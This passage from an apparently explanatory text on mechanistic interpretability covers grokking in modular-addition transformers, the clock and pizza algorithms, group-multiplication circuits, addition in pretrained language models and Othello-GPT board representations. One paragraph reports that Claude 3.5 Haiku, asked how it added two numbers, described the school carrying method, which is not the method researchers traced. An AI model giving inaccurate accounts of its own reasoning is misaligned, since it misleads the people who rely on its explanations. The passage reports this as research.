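The greater-than study could not determine whether GPT-2 small compares years by arithmetic or by a memorized lookup. This question is easier to answer in small networks trained only on modular addition, because researchers can test every possible input and follow the network as it changes from memorizing answers to computing them. To add two numbers modulo 113, you add them and subtract 113 if the sum is 113 or more, so 50 + 80 gives 17. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a one-layer transformer does this and used the answer to explain grokking.

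### The network and its training

The network reads three tokens, "a b =", and predicts the sum at the equals sign. It has a 128-dimensional residual stream, four attention heads and one MLP with 512 neurons, but no layer normalization. The researchers trained it on 30 per cent of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

They also used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, so a weight stays large only if it improves the predictions enough. The network soon answered all the training pairs correctly but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, its test accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent.

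### Addition as rotation

Suppose each number n from 0 to 112 lies on a circle at the angle wn, where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k is called the frequency. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. Adding 113 makes k full turns and leads back to the same point, so the circle gives the sum modulo 113.

The network does not handle angles directly. It represents them by their cosines and sines, in a procedure that Nanda and colleagues call Fourier multiplication:

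1. The embedding converts a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

3. For every possible answer c, the output weights compute

   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

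4. The network does this for several frequencies and adds up the results to get the logit of c.

Step 3 doesn't require multiplying activations again, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants that the output weights can store. The final cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right answer.

In the main network, the frequencies are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, a = 50 lies 22/113 of a turn around the circle and b = 80 lies 103/113 of a turn around. Adding these gives 125/113, which is one full turn plus 12/113. The number 17, which is 50 + 80 modulo 113, also lies at 12/113.

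One frequency is enough in principle to identify the right answer, but some wrong answers score almost as high. The table shows the cosines for three possible answers, with all frequencies weighted equally.

| Frequency | c = 17 (right) | c = 18 | c = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1.00 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1.00 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
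| Sum | 5.00 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

At frequency 14, the answer 25 scores 0.998, nearly the same as the answer 17. Frequency 35 places 25 nearly opposite 17 on the circle, so summing the scores across frequencies separates the two answers clearly.

### Four lines of evidence

Nanda and colleagues first examined periodic patterns in the network. The embedding matrix has sizeable components at only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and the later parts of the network use five of these. The attention weights, neuron activations and logits also vary periodically as the inputs a and b change. These patterns are unlikely to arise by chance, but they do not show how the network combines them.

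The weights provide more direct evidence. The matrix that maps the 512 MLP neurons to the logits has a rank of approximately 10, so the logits depend almost entirely on ten directions in the neurons' activations, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The residual from this approximation has less than 0.55 per cent of the matrix's norm. Along each direction, a multiple of cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)) explains between 93 and 98 per cent of the variance in the MLP's activations. A weighted sum of the five final cosines, with only five adjustable coefficients, explains 95 per cent of the variance in about 1.4 million logits.

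Products and sums of sines and cosines at a single frequency explain more than 85 per cent of the variance in 433 of the 512 neurons. Two attention heads each compute such products for one frequency by multiplying attention weights by values, both of which vary with a and b. The other two heads mainly amplify the embeddings.

Finally, the researchers replaced or removed parts of the network. The table gives the loss, the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the network assigns to the right answer. Guessing uniformly among 113 answers would give a loss of 4.73.

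| Change to the trained network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with the fitted formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten directions from the MLP | 5.27 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Replace the logits with the five weighted cosines | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |

The evidence for this algorithm is much stronger than the evidence for the circuits in GPT-2 small. When researchers replaced the network's output with an explicit formula, the predictions improved slightly. Isolating the GPT-2 small circuits usually reduced performance somewhat, and their components were whole attention heads and MLPs.

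The least clear step is how the MLP multiplies sines and cosines. The algorithm needs these products at five frequencies, but only two attention heads supply any of them, so the MLP must produce the rest. Its neurons apply ReLU, which sets negative inputs to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The paper fits formulas to the neurons' activations but doesn't derive how ReLU produces a product.

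### Three phases of grokking

With the algorithm known, Nanda and colleagues could measure how much of it was present at each point in training. They defined two measures:

- Restricted loss is the loss after removing everything from the logits except a constant and the waves in a + b at the five final frequencies. It shows how well the new algorithm would do alone.
- Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing only those five frequencies. It shows how well the network would do without the new algorithm.

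Excluded loss relies on a difference between memorization and Fourier multiplication. Memorized answers should be spread over many frequencies, so removing five should do little harm, whereas a network that uses Fourier multiplication should fail without those five.

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | Falls | High |
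| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat | Flat | Rises | Starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Levels off | Keeps falling |

During circuit formation, the network relies more and more on Fourier multiplication for the training pairs, but this change is not visible in its training or test loss. Test performance remains poor because the memorized solution still interferes with answers to new pairs. The sum of the squared weights falls in this phase, which suggests that weight decay favours the new algorithm because it needs smaller weights. In the cleanup phase, weight decay removes the memorized solution and test loss drops. Grokking therefore looks sudden in the test results even though the algorithm develops gradually.

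The two measures cannot predict grokking in a new task because computing them requires already knowing the final algorithm, and usually its frequencies. Nanda and colleagues mention a version for modular addition that tries all 56 frequencies, but say they have no general way to predict when the sudden improvement will occur.

Further runs supported the role of weight decay and limited data in grokking. Without weight decay or other regularization (a constraint that discourages overfitting), the network never generalized, and excluded loss did not rise. Dropout could replace weight decay, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights could not. When the researchers trained on at least 60 per cent of the pairs, the network generalized without a delay. With 10 or 20 per cent, it did not generalize within 40,000 epochs.

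The algorithm appeared in every network that generalized under weight decay, including two-layer transformers and networks trained with the moduli 53 and 109. Four repetitions of the main experiment, each from different random starting weights, ended up with different frequencies, three or four per network. The formula describes some networks much less completely than the main one. In a network trained on 80 per cent of the pairs, the cosines explained only 64 per cent of the variance in the logits.

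### The pizza algorithm

A network that places numbers on a circle can add them in more than one way. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers to add modulo 59 and found a second method besides Fourier multiplication. They call Fourier multiplication the clock algorithm because it adds angles the way one adds hours on a clock face. The second method, the pizza algorithm, appeared in a transformer whose attention was fixed to give both numbers the same weight on every input.

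A network that uses the pizza algorithm averages the two points on the circle. Their midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The second factor depends only on the sum, so all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, and different sums have different lines. The region closest to each line looks like two opposite slices of a pizza. The network only has to determine which pair of slices contains the midpoint, and it can do this with absolute values instead of products. ReLU neurons compute absolute values easily, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

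The two algorithms predict different logits for an answer c:

- clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor makes the pizza algorithm less certain when a and b are far apart on the circle. On a clock face, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, but their sums are 8 and 10, so the sum cannot be determined from the midpoint alone.

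When Zhong and colleagues reduced the fixed-attention network's embeddings to one circle, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the logits, compared with 75 per cent for the clock formula. The network's accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent with one circle but was 91.4 per cent with three. Circles at other frequencies help because numbers opposite each other on one circle may not be opposite on another. A standard transformer, which used the clock algorithm, still had 100 per cent accuracy with three circles.

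The researchers then varied how strongly attention could depend on the input. As this dependence increased, one-layer networks switched abruptly from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm, with wider networks switching at a higher level. Some networks seemed to use both algorithms, each at different frequencies. The task and the training data were the same throughout, so they do not determine which algorithm a network learns.

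Many networks used neither algorithm in its standard form. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers, and 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers, had embeddings that met the study's strict criterion for a circle. Other embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left largely unexplained. Nanda and colleagues found more uniform results, but they used a narrower range of architectures and looked for important frequencies instead of clean circles.

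### Matrices or cosets

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set with a suitable rule for combining any two elements into a third. The 120 ways to rearrange five objects form another group, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks on group operations like these to test whether different networks learn the same solution.

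They proposed an algorithm based on representations, which assign a matrix ρ(g) to every element g so that multiplying matrices has the same effect as combining elements:

1. The embeddings convert the inputs a and b into ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. The neurons multiply them to get ρ(ab).
3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, of ρ(ab) multiplied by the matrix of the inverse of c.

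If c is the right answer, the inverse cancels it and step 3 produces the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations in a plane and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so Fourier multiplication is a special case of this algorithm.

The researchers examined a network with one hidden layer trained on rearrangements of five objects. It used two representations: a single number that records whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps, and a set of 4 × 4 matrices. The traces of these representations explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the logits. Removing the product of the 4 × 4 matrices from the neurons' activations raised the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, which is worse than guessing.

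Chughtai and colleagues then trained two architectures on seven groups, with four random starts for each combination. They concluded that all the networks used the same general algorithm but learned different representations. In 50 further runs on rearrangements of five objects, they changed only the random starting weights, and both the representations and their number varied. They call this evidence for weak universality (a shared principle) and against strong universality (the same features and circuits in every network).

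In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the setup for five and six objects and disputed the algorithm. They noticed that the input to almost every neuron took only a few values, and that each value corresponded to a coset. A typical coset in these networks is the set of all rearrangements that move an object from one particular place to another.

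Two rearrangements in succession move an object from place X to place Y if the first moves it from X to some intermediate place and the second moves it from there to Y. The network can check this without multiplying matrices. In an example from the paper, each rearrangement adds a number to a neuron's input, depending on the intermediate place:

| Intermediate place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
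| Number from the first rearrangement | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Number from the second rearrangement | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The two numbers cancel only if the intermediate places match. A nonzero total means the combined rearrangement does not move the object from X to Y. ReLU passes on only positive totals, so a second neuron with the signs reversed has to detect the negative ones. Five starting places and five destinations give 25 such checks, which together identify any rearrangement. Stander and colleagues also found at least two neurons in every network that recorded whether the number of swaps was even or odd.

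The two explanations are hard to tell apart from the logits. The trace of each 4 × 4 matrix is one less than the number of objects the permutation leaves in place, so the trace in step 3 is one less than the number of objects that c puts in the same place as the right answer does. Adding up 25 ideal coset checks gives the same number of objects. A good fit between logits and traces therefore supports both explanations equally, and telling them apart requires looking at the neurons. Stander and colleagues observed only a few distinct values in the neurons, which favours the coset explanation.

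The disagreement is a reason for caution across the field, because it arose in very small networks on a task with complete data and well-understood mathematics, and both groups supported their explanations with interventions. Removing the part of a network that carries some quantity can show that the network needs it, but may not show how the network computes it, since several procedures may produce the same quantity.

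### A common description

Cosets of this kind require a modulus with factors, as in addition modulo 6, where the numbers split into {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5}, but 113 is prime. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, therefore loosened the definition. An approximate coset is a set of numbers that lie close together on the circle for a given frequency.

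At frequency 14, for example, numbers that differ by 8 are neighbours, so 1, 9, 17, 25 and 33 form an approximate coset around 17. A neuron that is active for sums in this set narrows down the answer without identifying it. Numbers have different neighbours at other frequencies, and only the right answer is close to the centre of all the sets. This explains why the wrong answer 25 scored so high at frequency 14 in the example above but not at frequency 35.

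McCracken and colleagues compare the procedure to the Chinese remainder theorem, which reconstructs a number from its remainders. If a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. The network similarly combines approximate information from several frequencies.

They proved that the number of frequencies needed for a clear margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus n. If the network simply adds m randomly chosen cosines, the right answer beats every other by more than δm, with a probability of at least ρ, provided that

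m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For n = 113, six frequencies are enough for a 90 per cent chance of a margin above 0.1m. Nanda and colleagues' main network had five. The number of frequencies also grew roughly logarithmically with n in experiments on clock networks, pizza networks and plain MLPs, which covered both prime and composite moduli.

In networks with one to four layers, replacing first-layer neurons with simple sine waves usually left accuracy unchanged. Later layers in transformers required more complicated formulas. Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings learned every possible frequency, but adding either embeddings or another layer reduced the number to a handful. This reduction lacks an explanation.

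Although the common description covers both the clock and pizza algorithms, they treat pairs on opposite sides of the circle differently, so someone who wanted to predict a network's weak spots would need to know which one it used. McCracken and colleagues deliberately leave out such details. They conjecture that their description extends to all groups, based on cosets in permutation networks and approximate cosets in modular addition, but they tested no groups between these two cases.

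### How the frequencies emerge

Random starting weights evidently influence which frequencies a network learns, and He, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain how in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons to add modulo 23. Each neuron's weights start as a random mixture of all 11 possible frequencies. By the end of training, each neuron has only one frequency, and together the neurons cover all 11.

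The frequencies compete within each neuron. At a given frequency, a neuron's input weights form a wave with phase φ (how far the wave is shifted), and its output weights form another with phase ψ. The waves grow fastest when ψ is close to 2φ, and training moves the phases towards this relation. A frequency that starts large and well aligned grows faster and faster until it dominates the neuron. He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism because the starting weights determine which frequency dominates. It gives a concrete reason, at least for modular addition, for the variation between random starts that Chughtai and colleagues observed.

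A single neuron gives a noisy answer. Its output contains the useful term cos(w(x + y − j)), where x and y are the inputs and j is a possible answer, along with terms that depend on the neuron's own phase. If the phases within each frequency are evenly distributed, most of the unwanted terms cancel. For a simplified network whose neurons square their inputs, and for two different inputs, the researchers proved that the logits are proportional to

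- p/2 − 1 for the right answer, x + y
- p/4 − 1 for the answers 2x and 2y
- −1 for all other answers

where p is the modulus. When adding 3 and 5 modulo 23, the right answer 8 gets 10.5, while 6 and 10 get 4.75 each. The network is therefore correct, but the false peaks remain as a systematic flaw.

To test whether squaring could stand in for ReLU, the researchers replaced the activation function in a trained ReLU network. Accuracy stayed at 100 per cent with x² or |x| but fell to about 4 per cent with x or x³. They explain that ReLU(x) = (x + |x|)/2, and that the x terms cancel across neurons with evenly distributed phases. This leaves the absolute value, which the pizza algorithm also uses.

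He and colleagues also describe grokking in three stages, but their stages differ somewhat from the earlier ones. In their network, the waves that later dominate are already growing during memorization, and the weights keep growing during the first stage of generalization. In Nanda and colleagues' transformer, the final frequencies played no part in memorization, and the weights shrank while the circuit formed. The two networks differ in architecture, modulus and amount of training data, so the course of grokking may depend on the setting. The proofs cover the growth of the waves in simplified conditions, with small starting weights and all pairs available for training, while the account of grokking rests on experiments.

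### Addition in pretrained language models

Language models learn ordinary addition, in which 50 + 80 is 130, from general text. Because there is no modulus, the model has to track the size of the sum as well as its position on a circle. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, after training it further on addition problems. They found periodic components in its internal predictions, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. MLPs mainly used slowly varying components to estimate the size of the answer, while attention layers mainly used quickly varying ones to determine properties such as whether it is even. The pretrained model's number embeddings already contained periodic components. Models trained on addition from scratch lacked the quickly varying ones and were less accurate.

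In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters and found that each represents a number approximately as a helix, which combines circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 and a straight line for size. They argue that the models add by a version of the clock algorithm. Attention heads bring the helices for a and b to the last position, and MLPs turn them into a helix for a + b. Patching in activations fitted to this description preserved much of the models' performance. However, they could not determine how individual neurons combine the two helices, which is also the least complete part of the original account of modular addition.

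Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues had come to a different conclusion in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). They found that many individual MLP neurons, mainly in Llama 3 8B, respond to simple patterns, such as a number within a certain range or a result with a certain remainder. Each neuron raises the logits of answers that fit its pattern, and the right answer gets the highest logit because many neurons raise it. The researchers call this a bag of heuristics. Disabling the neurons whose patterns matched a problem lowered accuracy much more than disabling the same number of other important neurons.

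These findings conflict less than their labels suggest. A neuron that is active for every result ending in 5 follows a heuristic, but its activity also has a period of 10. A neuron that is active for results within a broad range can contribute to the slowly varying part. Together, such neurons could therefore produce the periodic components and the helix. The remaining disagreement is whether the neurons jointly carry out a rotation that works for any pair of numbers, or whether each learned a separate pattern that covers some cases. Finding a helix in the activations is not enough to settle this, just as the logits were not enough to distinguish the explanation based on matrices from the one based on cosets.

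Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar division of work in a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), they used circuit tracing, which follows a computation through learned features, to examine how the model adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimated that the sum was in the low nineties, while another computed from the final digits, 6 and 9, that it had to end in 5. Together they gave 95. The features for the final digits were also active in texts that required the same addition without stating it as a sum, so the model had not just memorized the problem as a phrase. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one, which is not the method the researchers found.

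## Othello-GPT and the representation of the board

In the studies described so far, researchers started from a task and looked for the components that carry it out. The first work on Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained on moves from the board game Othello, was instead a study of representations. Researchers wanted to know whether the model's activations contain a description of the board, which is never part of its input. They did not look for the circuits that compute and use this description until 2023.

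### A model that receives only moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, with Black moving first and four discs already in the centre. Each move must trap at least one horizontal, vertical or diagonal line of opposing discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so a disc can change colour many times during a game.

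In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer to predict the next move in Othello. The model had eight layers, eight attention heads per layer and a 512-dimensional residual stream. Each of its 60 tokens stood for a move to one square outside the centre, without giving the colour of the disc. Nothing in the input indicated that C4 is next to B4.

The researchers trained one model on championship games and another on synthetic games. The championship set contained about 140,000 games between human experts, a fifth of which they kept for validation. For the synthetic set, they generated 20 million training games of random legal moves. On new games, the move the model rated most probable was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time for the synthetic model and 5.17 per cent for the championship model, compared with 93.29 per cent for an untrained model.

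Memorized games cannot explain this. The researchers trained another model without games that began with C5, one of Black's four opening moves, and its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent. The model may have seen some of the test positions in training, because different orders of moves can lead to the same board, but it had not seen the test games.

### Reading the board with probes

To look for the board inside the model, Li and colleagues trained probes on the residual stream. For each square, a probe takes the stream vector x after some layer and predicts whether the square is black, white or empty. They compared two kinds:

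- linear probe: softmax(Wx)
- nonlinear probe: softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x))

The linear probe can only compute weighted sums of the activations, while the nonlinear probe has a hidden layer that lets it also combine them nonlinearly. The table shows the lowest error rate each kind of probe reached in any layer of Othello-GPT.

| Model | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly initialized | 26.7% | 25.4% |
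| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on synthetic games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

Always answering "empty" would be wrong 47 per cent of the time, and both probes did much better than that even on a random network. This is unsurprising, because random weights still preserve some information about earlier moves. The nonlinear probe especially needs this control, since a powerful enough probe might compute the board from the moves by itself. Adding a hidden layer to the probe hardly helped on the random network but removed most of the errors on the synthetic model, so training must have made the board much easier to read.

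### Editing the board

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. Li and colleagues therefore changed the activations until the probe read a different board, then checked whether the predicted moves changed accordingly. To switch a disc from white to black, for instance, they repeatedly adjusted the stream vector by

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

where L is the probe's loss when the target is the edited board and α is the step size. They edited only the last position, but had to repeat the edit after several layers. When they edited a single layer, the next layer could restore the original disc, presumably from information the edit had left in place.

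The researchers tested 1,000 edits that led to boards reachable in legal play and 1,000 that led to unreachable boards. For an edited board with N legal moves, they took the model's N most probable moves and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves missed. The model averaged 0.12 errors on reachable boards and 0.06 on unreachable ones. Without the edits, its predictions averaged 2.68 and 2.59 errors against the same boards.

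These results are good evidence that the model uses the represented board. The researchers chose each edit to change the probe's reading, not the predicted moves, so the procedure did not guarantee that the predictions would match the rules of Othello. By contrast, the search by Makelov and colleagues that produced an interpretability illusion directly targeted a change in the model's answer. The edits also worked for boards that no legal game can reach, so they did not merely make the activations resemble those from some other game.

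### Mine and yours

Li and colleagues concluded that the representation was nonlinear "in an essential way". Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that this conclusion depended on how the squares were labelled. They trained linear probes on the same synthetic model to classify each square as mine, yours or empty, where "mine" means occupied by the player whose turn it is.

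Two moves show why the labels matter. Black opens on C5 and White replies on E6. The disc on C5 stays black and the one on E4 stays white. Suppose that the activations contain, for each square, a value r of +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours".

| Moves so far | Player to move | Black disc on C5 | White disc on E4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C5 | White | yours, r = −1 | mine, r = +1 |
| C5, E6 | Black | mine, r = +1 | yours, r = −1 |

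Neither disc changed colour, but both values of r changed sign. To recover the colour, a probe has to multiply r by a second value s, which is +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of r and s plus a constant. For each disc, the two weighted sums in the table add up to zero, so the constant must be positive for both results to indicate black and negative for both to indicate white. No linear probe can satisfy both conditions, but a probe with a hidden layer can compute the product.

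This also explains the size of the errors in the original linear probes. About 47 per cent of squares are occupied. A probe that classified every empty square correctly but assigned colours at random would be wrong on half of the occupied squares, or about 23.5 per cent of all squares. Li and colleagues' linear probes had error rates of 20.4 to 24.3 per cent on the trained models.

With the new labels, the best linear probe classified 99.6 per cent of squares correctly, compared with 75.0 per cent for a linear probe with the old labels and 98.7 per cent for a nonlinear one. Guessing the most common state for each square at each point in the game was correct 61.8 per cent of the time. This is a better baseline than the study's random-network control, which scored at most 37 per cent, less than always answering "empty" would.

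The linear probes also made the edits simpler. Instead of repeated adjustments, Nanda and colleagues added one vector to the stream in each layer:

x′ = x + αd

where d is the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" at the chosen square. Changing a disc's colour in this way left an average of 0.10 errors in the predicted moves, about as few as the nonlinear method (0.12). Removing a disc left 0.02, against 0.11 for the nonlinear method. As before, they had to edit several layers for the predictions to change. In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin (2024) re-created the linear probes and also reported nearly perfect edits.

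The original claim was therefore right that the model represents the board but wrong about the form of that representation. A person would naturally label the pieces black and white. For a model that has to predict moves for both sides, it matters more whether a piece belongs to the player whose turn it is, because the same rule then applies to both sides. A linear probe may fail only because the researchers chose the wrong labels.

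### Empty squares, flipped discs and the endgame

Because the residual stream is a sum, Nanda and colleagues could trace a linear representation back to the components that write it. They began with empty squares. A square is no longer empty once its token has appeared in the sequence, so the model can track this just by collecting the earlier moves, which heads in the first layer do. On average, their output for a played square points almost opposite to the probe's "empty" direction, with a cosine similarity of −0.862. A probe could distinguish empty from occupied squares with 76.8 per cent accuracy before these heads and 98.9 per cent after them.

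Some heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's. They alternate between odd and even positions, which fits a board stored as "mine" and "yours".

Flipped discs were harder to explain, but a linear probe could also read which discs the latest move had flipped. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flipped discs it found with the share of its findings that were correct, was 97 out of 100. Subtracting the "flipped" direction for one of these discs changed the predicted moves to fit a board on which that disc had not flipped. Measured against that board, the predictions averaged 0.486 errors, compared with 1.686 without the edit.

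A person would use the flips to update the previous board after every move. The model cannot do this for a whole game, because a game has up to 60 moves and the model has only eight layers. It also computes the boards for all positions in parallel, so the finished board for an earlier position is available too late to help compute the current one. Nanda and colleagues thought the representation of flips was a clue to how the model computes the board, but they did not work out the computation.

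If the model uses the board to find legal moves, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. To check this, the researchers applied the board probes and the logit lens after every layer. From about the middle of the game, the correct moves sometimes appeared before the complete board, and this became more common towards the end. The effect persisted when the researchers required only 90 per cent of the board to be correct, or only the discs that make the moves legal.

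The model may have a shortcut for the endgame. Few squares are empty by then, and each is more likely to be a legal move, so some information about its neighbours may be enough. Yet editing the model's representation of the board still worked late in the game, with 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without an edit. The researchers therefore suggested that the board circuit is one of several that contribute to the predictions.

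### One algorithm or many local rules

Researchers who disagree about whether Othello-GPT has a "world model" often mean different things by the term. The weakest claim is that a probe can decode the board from the model's activations. A stronger claim is that the model uses this representation of the board to predict moves. The strongest is that it computes the board by general rules, much as a short program would. The probes support the first claim and the edits support the second, but neither shows how the model computes the board.

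*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report that jylin04 posted on the AI Alignment Forum in July 2024, examines individual neurons to see how the model computes the board and the legal moves. The researchers' best guess was that the model combines many independent rules, each limited to a small part of the board, but they could not rule out that it also uses a compact algorithm.

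In one such rule, neuron 421 in layer 1 responds when a player has just moved to A4 with B4 and C4 occupied. It shifts the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards the player who just moved. A neuron in layer 0 suppresses neuron 421 when B4 is empty. The rule is often right, because a move at the edge tends to capture the discs next to it. However, it ignores whose discs were on B4 and C4, so it can be wrong, and later layers then have to correct the result. Neuron 421 does not apply the same rule elsewhere on the board.

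The legal moves seem to depend on similar detectors. There are 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal, such as a line of opposing discs with one's own disc at the end. A neuron counted as a detector if its activity identified a group of patterns that make the same move legal, with an F1 score above 0.99. Detectors in layers 4 to 6 covered 75.2 per cent of the patterns. Ablating detectors in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the corresponding move by an average of only 1.5 per cent, while ablating those in the last layer raised it by 15 per cent. The detectors therefore affect the predictions, but most have small individual effects and some counteract others.

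Other neurons respond mainly to the move number. This helps because corner squares, for example, are never legal in the first few moves.

A reader of the report objected that local checks do not rule out an algorithm. A program that tests for legal moves with a few nested loops also performs many local checks when it runs, and the loops would not be visible if a parallel machine performed those checks all at once. On this view, the important question is whether a short description can generate the whole list of rules. Another reader doubted that a transformer of this size could do much better, since even a general rule needs a separate check for every place on the board. One of the researchers found this doubt plausible.

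*Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, a write-up of a bachelor's thesis, describes rules that share a form. Each rule specifies a square and a direction, and applies if a given number of "mine" discs have to flip before the line reaches a "yours" disc on that square. A list of such rules can be described briefly, but the model would follow the general rule only if it applied the form consistently across the whole board. The neuron for A4 shows that at least some of its rules are cruder. A similar dispute concerns whether language models add numbers by trigonometry or by a bag of heuristics.

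### Testing the model from outside

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested world models without looking at activations. They argue that a high rate of legal moves is weak evidence of a world model. In their example, a version of Connect Four, players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. A model that picks columns at random has no information about the board, but if each column holds 1,000 discs, the columns are rarely full and its next move is legal in more than 99 per cent of positions.

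They designed two tests that compare longer continuations of a game:

- Compression: if two sequences of moves lead to the same board, the model should accept the same continuations after both.
- Distinction: if two sequences lead to different boards, the model should accept the continuations that are legal on only one of them after the right sequence and reject them after the other.

A model accepts a continuation if it gives each move in it a probability above 1 per cent. For two sequences, precision is the share of the model's predicted differences that are real, and recall is the share of the real differences that the model predicts. The researchers applied the tests to both of Li and colleagues' models.

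| Model | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Synthetic | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The synthetic model passed almost perfectly, while the championship model failed. In another experiment, Vafa and colleagues let each model play whole games but sometimes replaced its move with a random legal one. With 10 per cent of moves replaced, the championship model completed 5 per cent of games without an illegal move, compared with 97 per cent for the synthetic model.

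The compression score of zero probably exaggerates the failure. A pair of sequences counts as a failure if even one sampled continuation contains a move whose probability falls below 1 per cent after the other sequence, so a change from 1.1 to 0.9 per cent is enough. A model of expert play can also be expected to give bad but legal moves very low probabilities. The experiment with replaced moves avoids this problem because it counts only illegal moves, and it confirms that the championship model fails in unfamiliar positions.

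Vafa and colleagues say that earlier measures showed the two models performing similarly, but in the original study the championship model already made far more illegal moves than the other model. Its nonlinear probe also had an error rate of 9.4 per cent, compared with 1.7 per cent for the other model's probe. The new tests show how much such errors can matter over a whole game.

The tests assess whether a model's predictions consistently depend on the board, regardless of the order of moves that led to it. They don't show how the model computes the board, so they cannot settle the dispute over heuristics. Models trained on random legal moves passed the tests, and both the report on heuristics and the work by Nanda and colleagues concern models of this kind. A large enough collection of local rules can apparently produce nearly coherent play.

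### Other models and conflicting rules

Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral and LLaMA-2. They measured whether the models predicted legal moves and how closely the board features that different models learned matched, reporting an accuracy of up to 99 per cent for the matching. They did not train probes to read the discs after a sequence of moves, or edit a model's representation of the board. The study therefore supports the claim that different models learn a similar layout of the board, but it does not replicate the evidence that a model tracks the discs and uses that information.

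*How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) compares methods for decoding the board from Othello-GPT. It reports that sparse autoencoders can identify features for a disc's colour and stability, and argues that linear probes mainly find features that are useful for classification. These results are evidence about which features can be decoded from the model, but not about the rules that produce them.

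In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) examined what happens when a model has to learn conflicting rules. They use "world model" for any internal representation from which one can reconstruct the state of the process behind the data, and so avoid the requirement of general rules. They trained eight-layer transformers on equal mixtures of ordinary Othello and one of three variants:

- In NoMidFlip, the same moves are legal on a given board, but only the two outermost discs of a trapped line flip.
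- In DelFlank, trapped discs disappear, and players may move next to any of their own discs.
- Iago is ordinary Othello with the tokens for the squares shuffled.

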